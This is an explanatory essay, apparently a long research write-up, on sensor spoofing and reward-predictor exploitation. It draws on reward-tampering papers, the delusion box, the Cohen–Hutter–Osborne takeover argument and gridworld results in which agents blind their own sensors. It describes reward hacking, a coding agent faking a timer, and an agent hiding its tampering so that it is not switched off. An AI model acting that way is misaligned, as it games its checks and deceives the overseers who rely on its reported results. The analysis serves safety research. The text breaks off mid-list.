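# Sensor spoofing and predictor exploitation: two ways to fool a learned reward

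## How a learned reward predictor scores the world

A learned reward predictor, also called a reward model or reward head, is a trained model that scores how well an AI system has done its task. Its input can be an observation (such as a camera image), a history of observations, or a model's internal state. Engineers use one when nobody can write a formula for success, and the AI system then learns, or plans, to raise the score. But the score can rise without the task being done, and this can happen in two ways that need different fixes.

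Suppose a robot has the task of putting a diamond in a box, and a reward predictor scores images from a camera above the box. The robot could get a high score in two ways while leaving the box empty. It could tape a photograph of a diamond in that same box over the lens, and anyone watching the feed would say the job is done. Or it could move a lamp and some scraps of foil until the camera records a blotchy pattern of light that the reward predictor scores highly, even though no person would see a diamond in it.

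The photograph is a case of **sensor spoofing**, in which the agent alters the world or the sensor so that observations show a success that has not happened. The pattern of light is a case of **predictor exploitation**, in which the agent gets a high score from an observation that the reward predictor overrates, although the observation does not show success.

The diamond comes from a thought experiment by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on the theory of AI safety. In ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a diamond sits in a vault under several cameras, and the problem is to tell whether it stays there or only appears to because someone has tampered with the cameras or left a fake. An earlier version of the picture on the lens appears in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021), which describes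 a simulated agent that earns reward for the diamonds in its view and can add false ones, as if it had stuck small pictures on its own camera.

### The chain from world to score

Both failures happen somewhere along the same chain:

world state → sensor → observation → reward predictor → score → optimiser

The world state is how things actually are, including where the diamond is. A sensor turns part of that state into an observation, and the reward predictor turns the observation into a score. The score goes to an optimiser, which searches for high scores. The optimiser may be a policy in training (a policy is the rule an agent uses to pick its actions). It may also be an image generator in training, or a planner, which compares possible action sequences by their predicted results before acting. With a robot, the optimiser's choices change the world state, and the process repeats.

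A learned reward predictor *R* gives the world state *s* the score *R*(*O*(*s*)), where *O* is the sensor. The designer cares about *s*, but the optimiser receives only the score, which doesn't show whether a high value came from a diamond in the box, a change in what *O* delivers, or a mistake in *R*.

| | Diamond in the box | Photograph over the lens | Pattern of light |
|---|---|---|---|
| World state | Success | Failure | Failure |
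| Observation | Image of a diamond in a box | Image of a diamond in a box | Blotches, no diamond |
| A person's verdict on the image alone | Success | Success | Failure |
| Score | High | High | High |
| Link that fails | None | World state to observation | Observation to score |

The reward predictor scores the photograph as it was trained to, and a more accurate predictor would give the same image the same high score. With the pattern of light, the camera accurately records what is in front of it, but *R* then scores the image incorrectly.

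In the photograph case, the camera still shows whatever is in front of it, as Everitt and colleagues point out, so calling it broken would be slightly hasty. The robot has changed the relation between the image and the one fact that matters for the task, whether the diamond is in the box.

The third row of the table is important, and it needs a more careful definition of "a person". We use the term **reference judge** for an imagined competent judge who sees the same observation as the reward predictor and assumes that the sensors work as intended. The photograph convinces this judge, but the blotches do not. We can then split the error in any wrong score into an observation error (the gap between what the reference judge would conclude and what is true of the world) and a predictor error (the gap between the predictor's score and the reference judge's score).

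Other papers classify sensor spoofing and predictor exploitation under different names. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) counts inputs that trick the reward predictor as "reward gaming", and interference with the observation the predictor uses as one form of "reward tampering". Everitt and colleagues use the term "RF-input tampering", where RF stands for reward function.

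### How reward predictors are trained

The older way to reward a robot is to write the rule by hand. For example, a rule for putting a bowl on a plate might use the distance between them, plus a bonus once the bowl rests on the plate and the gripper is open. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives this example in a survey of 114 methods that replace such rules. Its main objection to hand-written rewards is the labour of writing a new rule for each task.

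A second difficulty is that many conditions cannot be computed from anything the robot measures. A program can compute the distance between two objects from their positions, but cleanliness requires other evidence, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026). Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024) ran into the same limit with *SERL*, a software package for training real robots. They could write a reward for inserting a circuit board from the position of the robot's hand, assuming the gripper holds the board rigidly, but for most tasks they had to get the reward from images.

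Leike and colleagues give the more general argument. Users often have only an implicit grasp of what they want, and for many tasks they can judge an outcome more easily than they can produce it. The proposed method therefore trains a reward predictor on users' judgements and leaves the agent to find out how to score well. They present the claim that judging is easier as an assumption and mention tasks for which it fails.

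The simplest method uses images of success and failure. In SERL, a person supplies positive and negative examples, and a classifier learns to output the probability *p* that an image shows the finished task. The reward is log *p*, which is about −4.6 when *p* is 0.01 and about −0.01 when *p* is 0.99. An image that moves the classifier from the first value to the second therefore raises the reward by about 4.6, whether or not the task is finished. *PAKT* (2026), a more recent robot-training method, uses a cruder rule. It trains one classifier for each of four assembly tasks, on images from cameras at the robot's wrist, and gives a reward of 1 when the classifier's output exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise. Raising the output further above 0.85 gains nothing, but a photograph or a trick of the light that pushes it past 0.85 earns the same reward as a finished task.

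Another recipe uses human comparisons. People see two attempts and say which is better, and training adjusts the reward predictor until its scores agree with their choices. In the usual formulation the probability that a person prefers attempt A to attempt B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

If two attempts have equal scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of being preferred, and an attempt with a two-point lead has about an 88% chance. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. A reward predictor trained this way has learned how people rank the attempts they saw, but it has no fixed score that means a task is done.

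Much current work starts instead from foundation models, large networks already trained on a broad range of images and text. One such model can score many tasks if it receives the instruction along with the video. *Robometer* (2026) is a general-purpose robotic reward predictor built around comparisons of whole attempts. *TOPReward* (2026) uses no reward training and computes a success score from the probabilities that a general vision-language model assigns to its next words. The two were compared on 279 recorded robot attempts, 150 of them successful, using a standard measure of ranking that is roughly the chance that a random success scores above a random failure. TOPReward's larger version reached 0.965, and Robometer's trained success head reached 0.930.

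Those figures are good, but they come from fixed recordings, made when no policy was being optimised for high scores. *Physical AI* warns that accuracy on existing records does not ensure reliability once optimisation drives a policy into new states. Liang and colleagues ran 27 evaluators on videos of real robots and found none that signalled when the decisive camera view was missing. A missing view is a milder problem than a faked one, so evaluators are unlikely to flag the photograph.

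### Unfamiliar inputs and chosen inputs

A reward predictor learns from a finite set of examples, which limits what it can get right. Liang and colleagues note that a success classifier can reject only the kinds of failed ending that its negative examples cover. If every failure in the training set shows an empty box in ordinary daylight, the classifier has not been trained to reject a scene with foil and a lamp.

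An **out-of-distribution input** is unlike those the predictor was trained on. Fog on the lens would produce one accidentally. The predictor may score such an input too high, too low or, by luck, correctly. An **adversarial input** is one that search or training has selected because a model misjudges it. It may be far from the training images, like the blotches, or almost indistinguishable from one of them to a person. The difference matters because an optimiser selects unfamiliar images for their high scores rather than sampling them at random, so it will tend to keep those that the predictor scores too high.

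If a photograph placed in front of the camera is a good enough print, the camera's image looks like the successes in the training set, and the reward predictor gives it the same score as the reference judge would.

### Two kinds of reward head

Researchers use the phrase "reward head" (a head is a small output network on top of a larger one) for two components with different functions. The first takes an observation and estimates whether, or how far, it shows success. The agent has no other source of reward, so this estimate defines the task for the optimiser. The classifiers in SERL and PAKT are of this kind.

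The other kind of reward predictor is a forecasting head inside a **world model**, a learned model that predicts what the agent will observe if it takes given actions. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes how a planner can use such a model to simulate candidate action sequences and choose among them, and how a policy can train inside its imagined episodes. Both uses require an estimate of how much reward an imagined episode would bring. The forecasting head learns to make this estimate from recorded rewards that came from another source.

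Dreamer 4, an agent that plays Minecraft, was trained with a learned reward predictor. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) took 2,541 hours of recorded human play and used the logged game events to mark where each of 20 tasks had succeeded. They trained a reward head to predict these marks, so the event log, rather than the head, determined what counted as a diamond. They then trained the policy on episodes generated by the world model to maximise the rewards that the head assigned. The agent found diamonds in the real game in 0.7% of hour-long episodes, without having practised there.

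A forecasting head is wrong when it disagrees with the reward that actually arrives, whereas a judging head has no other reward to be checked against and can be called wrong only by reference to what the designer wanted. The head's position in the network does not show which kind it is. *Dream to Remember* (2026), a method for steering robot policies, places a success classifier on top of a frozen world model and uses it to judge imagined states, while the reward in the actual environment is the benchmark's own success signal.

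A forecasting head can make its own errors, and a policy that trains on imagined episodes can exploit them. *Perception into Imagination* (2026) tries to reduce the mismatch between the head's training data and imagined episodes by running its world model forward along recorded actions, without further observations, and training the reward head on the resulting futures. *Dream to Remember* trains no reward head for one of its world models because that model is not accurate enough to optimise a policy inside it.

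But a forecasting head can also lead the robot to choose the wrong action when its forecasts are entirely correct. Suppose that in a few early trials a photograph slid over the lens of the camera above the box, and the judging head gave a reward. A world model trained on those trials learns, correctly, that a photograph on the lens brings reward. Its planner then compares two plans: fetching the diamond, which has a 70% chance of reward because the robot sometimes drops it, and taping the photograph over the lens, which has a 99% chance. The planner picks the tape because the forecasting head correctly predicts the reward, even though that reward comes from a fooled signal.

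*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) makes a related point about an idealised agent that learns its goal from the rewards it observes. Such an agent cannot use honest trials to distinguish "reward comes when the diamond is in the box" from "reward comes when the camera shows a diamond in the box", because both fit those trials equally well. Trials with a photograph on the lens do distinguish them, and they favour the second. The result concerns an ideal reasoner and rests on assumptions, so it does not show that any present robot will tape a photograph over its lens, but it does show why better forecasting alone is no protection.

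### No intent, and no outside attacker

An agent can spoof its sensors or exploit its reward predictor without intending to cheat. Everitt and colleagues define instrumental goals causally, so that an agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its observed reward. This definition doesn't require the agent to understand what it is doing, and they add that "competence often precedes comprehension". If a policy once knocks a photograph across the lens and collects a reward, ordinary training will make it do more of whatever it did just before. Luo and colleagues likewise warn that a policy in training can discover states that fool the success classifier. The policy can do this without knowing that a classifier exists.

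In computer security, a spoofer is usually an outsider who deceives a system, for example by broadcasting counterfeit satellite signals so that a ship's receiver reports the wrong position. Here the spoofer is the agent whose work the sensor is supposed to measure. It doesn't need to break in, because its job is to act on the world, and it earns reward for each successful spoof.

Predictor exploitation also differs from the attacks usually studied in security. In most research on adversarial inputs, the attacker can give the model any image. An agent, as Leike and colleagues note, has to find a way to make the misleading observations occur in its environment. The robot cannot write pixels into the camera's memory, so it can succeed only if some arrangement of lamp and foil produces the right blotches. An image generator in training does not have this restriction, because the reward predictor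 scores the generator's output directly.

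## Changing the world so that the sensors show success

A photograph taped over a lens changes what the camera delivers for a given state of the world. A fixed sensor function *O* leaves no room for this, so Everitt and colleagues give the function a second input. The observation at time *t* becomes

*O*ₜ = *O*(*S*ₜ; *θ*ₜ)

where *S*ₜ is the state of the world and *θ*ₜ describes how the features that matter for the task, such as whether the diamond is in the box, show up in the observation. A robot that fetches the diamond changes *S*, and a robot that tapes a photograph over the lens changes *θ*. Tampering, on their definition, means pushing *θ* outside the range that the designer intended.

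The definition needs an intended range because *θ* changes all the time without any tampering. If the camera sits on the robot's head, every turn of the head moves the diamond across the image. The robot's designers expect this, so turning the head is within the intended range, but holding a picture in front of the camera is outside it and counts as tampering.

This follows from how Everitt and colleagues understand the relation between state and observation. They define it, "somewhat loosely", by how changing a task-relevant feature a moment earlier would affect the reward function's input. If somebody lifts the diamond out of the box, it still disappears from the image after a small turn of the head, but the image doesn't change if there is a picture in front of the lens.

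A robot that has turned to face the wall fails this test too, because the image would be the same whether or not the diamond was there. Whether that counts as tampering depends on whether the designer planned for a robot that sometimes looks at walls, for example by training the reward predictor to give no reward for an image of a wall. The equation doesn't specify where the intended range ends, so the designer has to decide, and a designer who never thought about walls may not have an answer.

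Tampering in this sense is also slightly broader than sensor spoofing. A robot that smears grease on the lens pushes *θ* out of range, but the smeared image does not show success.

### Rocks and diamonds

In Everitt and colleagues' false-diamond example, the agent walks around a small grid and can push a diamond by walking into it. It sees only four tiles at a time, above and to the right of it, and the reward function receives the same view. The reward at each step is the number of diamonds in the most recent view of a goal area.

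Two special tiles let the agent tamper with its view. Visiting one adds a fake diamond to a tile in view, and visiting the other adds a fake rock. The fakes are attached to the agent's view rather than the grid, so they move with the agent. If it tries to add a fifth fake, all of them vanish.

Honest behaviour is quick here. The agent takes one step up and one step to the right, which pushes the diamond into the goal area, and then it stops. Spoofing takes longer:

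1. The agent walks to the fake-diamond tile, and a diamond appears in its view.
2. It returns to the tile until all four visible tiles show a diamond.
3. It walks to the goal area. The fakes have come along, so the goal tiles in view now seem to hold diamonds.

This second route brings the highest reward the agent can observe. We can roughly estimate that reward by assuming that spoofing takes 15 steps to set up and that the goal area fills the whole view at the end.

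| | Honest route | Spoofing route |
|---|---|---|
| Steps before the reward starts | 2 | 15 |
| Reward per step after that | 1 | 4 |
| Total after 10 steps | 8 | 0 |
| Total after 100 steps | 98 | 340 |
| Real diamonds in the goal area | 1 | 0 |

With these numbers, pushing the diamond gives the higher total score through step 19, and spoofing gives the higher total from step 20 onwards. An agent that plans only ten steps ahead would push the diamond, and one that plans a hundred steps ahead would fake it. Once every visible tile shows a fake diamond, the real one can't add anything to the score, so the agent no longer has a reason to do the task, even alongside spoofing.

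Everitt and colleagues conclude from the model only that a standard reinforcement-learning agent, one that maximises the total reward it receives, "may" have an instrumental goal to tamper with the inputs to its reward function. They trace a causal path from the agent's action to *θ*, from *θ* to the observation, and from the observation to the reward. Without such a path the agent could not have this goal, but the path alone does not show that the agent gains by tampering. That depends on the numbers, as it does in the grid.

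### The argument that a planner will spoof

The argument for expecting a planner to spoof has three premises:

1. The planner can predict what its sensors will show, including what they will show after it has interfered with them.
2. Spoofing is cheaper than the task.
3. The score depends only on what the sensors show.

Any of these conditions can fail, but if all three conditions hold, the planner predicts a higher score for the spoofing plan than for the honest plan and carries out the spoofing plan.

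Capable agents probably do learn to predict their surroundings. *General agents need world models* (2025) formally proves that any agent able to generalise to tasks with several steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that better performance or harder goals require a more accurate model. This only partly supports the premise about prediction, because a world model can be accurate about grippers and diamonds but poor at predicting what happens when something covers the camera lens, if nothing ever has. A robot with such a model would leave its camera alone out of ignorance. I wouldn't call that safe, because a loose photograph could accidentally cover the lens and supply the missing data.

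The second premise would be more accurate if it compared the expected scores of whole plans instead of calling spoofing "cheaper". In the grid, spoofing takes more than seven times as long to set up as the task takes to do, yet it still scores higher over a hundred steps. A spoofing plan's expected score depends on how reliably the spoof works, how much reward it gives, how long it lasts and how far ahead the planner looks. The designer can influence most of these. A camera behind a locked grille is harder to cover, and a supervisor who checks the box every evening shortens the time for which a spoof produces reward.

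When a reward predictor scores a single image, the score necessarily depends only on what the sensors show. That premise is weaker if the predictor scores the agent's beliefs about the world, or the whole history, which may show the taping itself. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* defends scoring the agent's beliefs but concedes that this requires the agent to have an accurate model of its environment. The agent has to learn that model from the sensors too, at least from readings taken before anyone spoofed them.

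The argument of Cohen, Hutter and Osborne also rests on the unstated premise that the agent chooses its actions by their predicted score. This is true of a planner by definition, but it may not be true of a policy shaped by training. The main objection to the argument starts from that possibility.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked what ideal agents would do if they could rewrite their own inputs. They imagined a "delusion box" between an agent and its surroundings. Every observation passes through the box, which at first leaves it unchanged. With each action, the agent both acts in the world and gives the box a program to run on the observations.

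The agents in this thought experiment are perfect reasoners that no computer could run, and they have already explored enough to assign a suitably high probability to the box existing. Ring and Orseau compared four such agents and offered arguments rather than strict proofs.

| Agent | What it maximises | Does it keep using the box? | Does the box blind it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward signal in its observations | Yes | No |
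| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal, defined by observations, as soon as possible | Yes | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about its environment | No | No |

The goal-seeking agent most closely resembles the robot with the diamond. Its goal is a test applied only to its observations, so it programs the box to output the shortest sequence of observations that passes. The reinforcement-learning agent has an easier task because its reward is a number within the observation, so it can replace that number with a 1 and leave the rest unchanged. Only the knowledge-seeking agent has a reason to avoid the box, since invented observations would teach it nothing about the outside world.

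Ring and Orseau also work out how likely the agent must think it is that the box exists. Let *P* be that probability and let *r* be the average reward, between 0 and 1, that the agent expects without the box. The reinforcement-learning agent will use the box at the latest when

*P* > 1 / (2 − *r*)

An agent that expects a reward of 0.5 from behaving honestly will switch to using the box by the time *P* passes 67%, and one that expects 0.9 will switch by the time *P* passes 91%. An agent that expects more from honest behaviour may therefore need a higher *P* before it switches. Either agent could switch earlier, because the derivation favours honesty by assuming that, if there were no box, honest behaviour would earn full reward and trying to use the box would earn nothing.

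The threshold can be far lower for the goal-seeking agent. Its goal loses half its value with every step of delay, so if faking the observations takes *k* fewer steps than reaching the goal, the agent will use the box once *P* exceeds 2⁻ᵏ. If faking saves ten steps, the threshold is about one in a thousand. An agent with such a steep discount could therefore choose a spoof that it expects to fail, though a more patient agent would need better odds.

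However, Everitt and colleagues point out that the incentive to tamper with an observation is weaker when the agent and the reward function share it, because the agent may need the information to choose its next actions. This restraint disappears when they use different observations. For example, a robot that finds its way with a camera on its wrist loses nothing by covering another camera above the box.

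Even a shared camera restrains the agent only while it still has something to look for. In rocks and diamonds, the four fakes cover the agent's entire view, so it has to find the goal area from memory. Once there, it can stand still and collect reward without seeing anything.

In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau make the agent vulnerable by letting the environment read and overwrite its program. In a simplified case, the best reinforcement-learning agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to keep its program intact. A goal-seeking agent faces a conflict, because using the delusion box to score replaces the real observations it may need to stay safe. It might find a safe place before switching on the box, or pursue the real goal instead if that is less dangerous. The need for real observations can therefore delay spoofing and sometimes prevent it, but an agent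 that has made itself safe no longer needs them.

### Two explanations of the same rewards

The delusion box thought experiment assumes that the agent has already found the box. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne explain how an agent could discover something like it on its own. They start from the point that trials without sensor tampering fit "reward tracks the world" and "reward tracks what the sensor shows" equally well. Cohen goes through the argument step by step in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

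Suppose a magic box had a screen that always truthfully displayed how good the world is on a scale from 0 to 1. A camera points at the screen, software reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The agent can explain its past rewards with a "distal" model, in which the reward equals the number on the box, or a "proximal" model, in which it equals the number the camera records. So far the two numbers have always been the same.

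An experiment can distinguish the two models, as putting a photograph on the lens does for the diamond robot. If the agent puts a sheet of paper with a different number between the magic box and the camera, the reward matches the number on the paper, even though the box is always correct. Making the evaluation perfect therefore doesn't help if the agent can still interfere with the channel that carries the result.

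Whether an agent would run the experiment depends on four assumptions. The agent must form hypotheses about an unfamiliar environment at least as well as a person does. It must plan rationally under uncertainty, and so be willing to put effort into getting useful information. It must not start with an overwhelming bias towards the distal model. Finally, the test must take little effort.

I would watch the assumption about bias, because it clearly fails for some systems. In Cohen's example of a chess program, "reward comes from winning at chess" is a far simpler explanation than one that involves planet Earth and a computer on it that simulates a chess game, so a rational chess agent would never test the second. But a robot that has to understand cameras and computers to do its work already has most of the proximal model, so the rest adds little complexity.

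The podcast's hosts ask Cohen whether the designers could hold up sheets of paper during training and tell the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen answers that they would need some signal to tell it with, such as a button, and that the data would then fit a slightly longer proximal model, in which reward is what the camera records unless somebody presses the button. He leaves open whether enough tricks of this kind could make the proximal model so complicated that the agent would ignore it, but thinks this is worth investigating.

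The argument goes further with two more assumptions: that an agent with enough possible actions could probably find a way to take control of everything that affects its reward, and that a sufficiently advanced agent would beat the people who tried to stop it. On these assumptions, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne write in an article for The Decoder, deploying such an agent would likely be incompatible with humanity's survival. An agent could cover a camera even if neither assumption were true. But Cohen expects people to switch off an agent that visibly misbehaves, so a far-sighted agent that couldn't prevent this would have a good reason to leave the camera alone, at least where anyone might notice.

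The main objection is that trained agents may not pursue reward at all. One of the hosts draws it from two online essays, including Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target*. On this view, the training process uses reward to select and adjust policies. The host compares this to breeding dogs. If a breeder always picks the dog that does a trick best, later generations may do the trick very well without ever having expected a treat. Similarly, a policy trained this way might put diamonds in boxes without pursuing a high score.

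Cohen replies with the example of an agent that has to play a series of unfamiliar video games. To do well, it must work out during each game what counts as success, and it can only do so by treating some of its observations as evidence about its goal. Those observations function as reward, and the agent can interfere with them. Cohen also doubts that a system could collect far more reward than any person could without in some sense trying to.

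I think the reply answers the objection for the agents it describes, but not for others. A policy that learned one task in training and receives no score afterwards doesn't need a theory about where reward comes from. It may still spoof if spoofing happened to earn reward during training, but it would be repeating a learned behavior, not testing what produces reward. The objection applies most clearly to a planner that compares its plans using a reward predictor, because the predicted score determines what it does next.

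### Tomatoes and a bucket

An early experiment showed that training can produce spoofing without any planning. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a set of small test environments, including one where the agent has to water tomato plants by walking over them. Each watered plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step, or about 26% over ten steps, so the agent has to keep returning to water them.

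The agent receives reward for the number of tomatoes that appear watered. One cell of the grid contains a bucket, and stepping into that cell represents the agent putting the bucket over its head. All the tomatoes then look watered, although the plants haven't changed. A second score, hidden from the agent, counts the tomatoes that really are watered.

The researchers trained two then-recent algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each, using 20 random starting points per algorithm and dropping the worst quarter of the runs. Both algorithms learned to earn high reward while doing poorly on the hidden score because, in the researchers' words, they "happily modify their observations instead of watering the tomatoes".

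Neither algorithm had a world model to predict what the bucket would do. They explored by making random moves, and training reinforced whichever moves had earned reward. So the premise that the agent can predict its own sensors matters for a planner, but not for an agent that learns by trial and error, provided it comes across the spoof often enough. That was easy in this grid because the bucket was an ordinary cell nearby. We can't infer from this result how often a robot in a cluttered room would come across an equivalent spoof.

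The bucket also hides from the agent which plants are dry, because the agent and the reward share one observation. Both algorithms still used the bucket, because staying in its cell brings the maximum reward and an agent that stays there doesn't need this information.

Leike and colleagues ask whether the test is fair. The agent can't tell from the observations and rewards it receives while it stands there whether it has found a bucket or a sprinkler that waters every plant at once. This is the same ambiguity that Cohen describes, in a very small world.

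The reward in this experiment was a hand-written count, which shows that sensor spoofing doesn't depend on a learned reward predictor. The researchers expected learned rewards to help with several of their other environments, but warned that modified observations could remain a problem even after sufficient training.

### When the measurement is software

The sensor in the tomato grid is a few lines of code that turn the state of the grid into a table of numbers, and many AI systems now work in settings where all measurements are made by software. Suppose a coding agent has to make a program run faster. A script reads the computer's clock before and after each run, and a shorter time earns a higher score. The agent replaces the clock function with one that always returns the same value, so every run appears to take no time.

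Tampering with the clock is similar to putting a photograph over the lens. The reference judge would conclude from the log that the program was now extremely fast. The log would stay the same even if somebody made the program ten times slower, so the tampering also meets Everitt and colleagues' test for a broken relation between state and observation. If an agent instead stored the answers to the test cases inside the program, the measured time would be correct, and the fault would be in the choice of test.

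The resemblance has limits. A robot's camera and the program that scores its images are usually separate things in separate places, but on a computer, the clock function and the line that converts a time into a score may sit in the same file. Editing the clock tampers with the reward function's input, while editing the conversion tampers with the reward function itself, which Everitt and colleagues treat as a separate problem with separate solutions. One of their examples suggests how weak the separation can be. Some versions of a Super Mario game contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent could perhaps use it to set the score directly, using only the game's controls.

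The intended range is also easier to state in software. Nobody can list every acceptable view of a box, but a designer can require that the clock function stay unchanged and check this by comparing the file before and after each run. This check protects only the parts that the designer thought to compare.

The other large difference is how easily an agent can try things out. Everitt and colleagues note that anyone with a copy of a reward function can feed it whatever input they like, but the relation between the world and a sensor is harder to query because its input is a state of the world. A robot has to find the tape, reach the lens and wait for the score. A coding agent that can run the timing script can change the clock, look at the result and change it back within seconds, so it can test many ways of spoofing in the time a robot takes to test one.

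## Searching for inputs that the reward predictor overrates

An agent that can try many options quickly will find more ways to spoof a sensor. It will also find more of the reward predictor's mistakes, which it can do without tampering with anything. If the predictor's scores contain errors, the option with the highest score tends to be one that the predictor overrates.

### The optimiser's curse

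*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis. Suppose an analyst estimates the value of several investments and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Even if the estimates are right on average, the chosen investment will on average be worth less than its estimate. An estimate can be the highest because the investment is good or because the analyst overestimated it, so choosing the highest favours overestimated investments as well as good ones.

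Suppose three investments are all worth nothing, and the errors in their estimated values follow a standard normal distribution, with an average of 0 and about two thirds of values between −1 and 1. The highest of the three estimates will then be 0.85 on average. With 1,000 worthless investments, that average rises to about 3.2. It grows slowly with the number of options. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which analyses picking the best-scored of *N* candidates, gives an upper limit of √(2 ln *N*), and even a million options would only bring the average to about 4.9.

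A slowly growing error can still overtake a fixed honest score. Suppose the diamond robot has one honest plan, which the reward predictor correctly scores at exactly 3. All its other plans leave the box empty and are worth 0, but the predictor's errors give each of them a score drawn from a standard normal distribution. A single worthless plan has a 0.135% chance of scoring above 3. With *N* worthless plans, the chance that at least one beats the honest plan is

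1 − (1 − 0.00135)ᴺ

The table gives this chance under "independent errors", along with what happens if the errors have a different structure but the same overall spread.

| Worthless plans | Independent errors | Half-shared errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1% | 7% |
| 100 | 13% | 6% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 17% | 99.9% |

With independent errors, the predictor is equally accurate in every row. It ranks 99.87% of randomly chosen worthless plans below the honest plan. The rows differ only in the number of plans, which changes the chance that the robot leaves the box empty.

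The half-shared column assumes that half the variance of each error is common to all the worthless plans (a correlation of 0.5). Glare from one lamp might have this effect, because it would distort the image in every plan carried out under it. Shared errors make extra plans less dangerous, since each extra plan's error is only partly new. But when the shared part happens to be large, many worthless plans outscore the honest one together, and removing the top plan leaves another worthless plan in first place. An error that affected the honest plan equally would cancel out of the comparison.

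*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) separates the two kinds of error in a formula. Its setting is a system that repeatedly proposes changes to itself, measures each one against the current version, and considers the change that measures best. On average, the measured gain of the best of *K* proposals exceeds the true gain by

(1 − *h*²) *σ κ* + *c*

Here *σ* is the spread of the measured gains, *κ* is the average maximum of *K* standard normal draws, *h*² is the share of the spread that comes from real differences between proposals, and *c* is the average error common to all proposals. With 100 proposals, a spread of 1 and no common error, the overstatement is about 0.5 if real differences make up 80% of the spread, and about 2.0 if they make up 20%. In simulations that they corrected in 2007, Smith and Winkler also found that expected disappointment decreases as the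 options' true values move further apart.

Heavy-tailed errors are mostly small but occasionally very large. The last column of the table uses one such distribution, Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation. With these errors, 100 plans are enough to give a worthless one an even chance of winning.

The shape of the tail also determines what very strong optimisation produces. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied policies trained to score highly on a learned reward predictor, with a penalty for moving away from a base model. If the predictor's error has light tails, loosening the penalty lets the best policies become arbitrarily useful. If the error has heavy tails, some policies earn arbitrarily high scores while being no more useful than the base model. Roughly, a light-tailed error is too small to produce an extreme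 score alone, so the policy also has to be good, whereas a heavy-tailed error can be large enough to produce the whole score. Kwa and colleagues measured reward predictors that looked light-tailed, which is mildly reassuring, but they warn that future ones may not be.

### Why a low average error is not enough

An optimiser can seek out situations that are rare in a test set. Suppose that one in 10,000 training images shows the foil and the lamp. The predictor gives these images a score of 2 when they deserve 0, and it scores everything else correctly, including a real success at 1. Its average error is only 0.0002, but a robot that can arrange the foil will do so every time and never deliver a diamond.

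In this example, an average error below 0.0001 would guarantee that the honest plan wins, because the predictor could then overrate the foil by no more than 1. If foil appeared in only one image in a million, the average error would have to be below one in a million. The rarer the worst situation is in the data, the lower the average error must be to give this guarantee.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) proves that a reward predictor with low average error can still permit a policy with high regret, which is the gap between the true reward that the policy earns and the most that any policy could earn. If the training data cover everything that the agent might do, a sufficiently low average error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error above zero, there are data distributions under which a predictor with that error permits a policy with high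 regret. These distributions give little weight to the situations that a bad policy would visit. Penalising a policy for moving away from a starting policy doesn't remove the problem in general.

Ordinary validation may not reveal this overrating. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) examines studies that fit a model to data, optimise decisions against it and then use a model to estimate the gain from those decisions. Researchers often defend such estimates by citing the model's accuracy, stability or calibration, or by using an evaluation model trained on held-out data. None of these is enough to rule out a spurious gain, even when the data come from a randomised trial.

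### Three results of planning through a world model

When a planner scores observations predicted by a world model, the search can also select a plan because of an error in the world model, so a plan with a high predicted score can fail in three ways.

| What the planner imagines | What the camera records | What exposes the failure |
|---|---|---|
| A tap on the table makes the diamond hop into the box | An empty box | Comparing the recorded image with the predicted one |
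| Foil and a lamp produce blotches that score highly | The predicted blotches | A person looking at the image |
| A photograph over the lens shows a diamond in the box | The predicted image of a diamond | A person looking inside the box |

In the case of the tap, the reward predictor scored the imagined observation correctly, but the world model was wrong to predict that the tap would produce it. This error is easy to detect, because when the robot actually taps the table, it records an empty box and gets a lower score than predicted. Nobody has to label anything, and the recording can be used to train a better world model.

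The blotches are an example of predictor exploitation. When the robot carries out the plan, the camera records the predicted image and the reward predictor gives it the predicted score, so the robot's experience matches its predictions. The error shows up only if somebody looks at the image and gives it a lower score.

The photograph also produces the predicted image and score, and here a person who looks only at the image will agree with the predictor. More labels from the same camera would train the predictor to keep rewarding the photograph. Exposing the spoof requires information from another source, such as a second sensor or someone who opens the box.

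Experience of the first kind also improves the world model, so it better predicts which arrangement of foil will produce the blotches and how to tape up the photograph. The search then stops selecting the tap on the table. The plans that replace it may do the task as intended, but they may also exploit the reward in ways that experience cannot correct.

A robot has to act on a false prediction to expose it, so a policy that trains entirely inside a world model can exploit the same error thousands of times before anyone runs the policy on a real robot.

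### When a longer search makes the plan worse

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often a search ends in a plan that succeeds only in the world model's predictions. They used three publicly released world models that predict compressed representations of future images. The planner tried to make the predicted final state as close as possible to a goal image. This distance replaces the score from a separately trained reward predictor, so the experiment tests errors in the world model rather than in a reward predictor.

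Their main planner uses the cross-entropy method, a common search procedure:

1. It draws 300 random sequences of actions.
2. The world model predicts where each sequence will lead, and the planner computes the distance from the goal.
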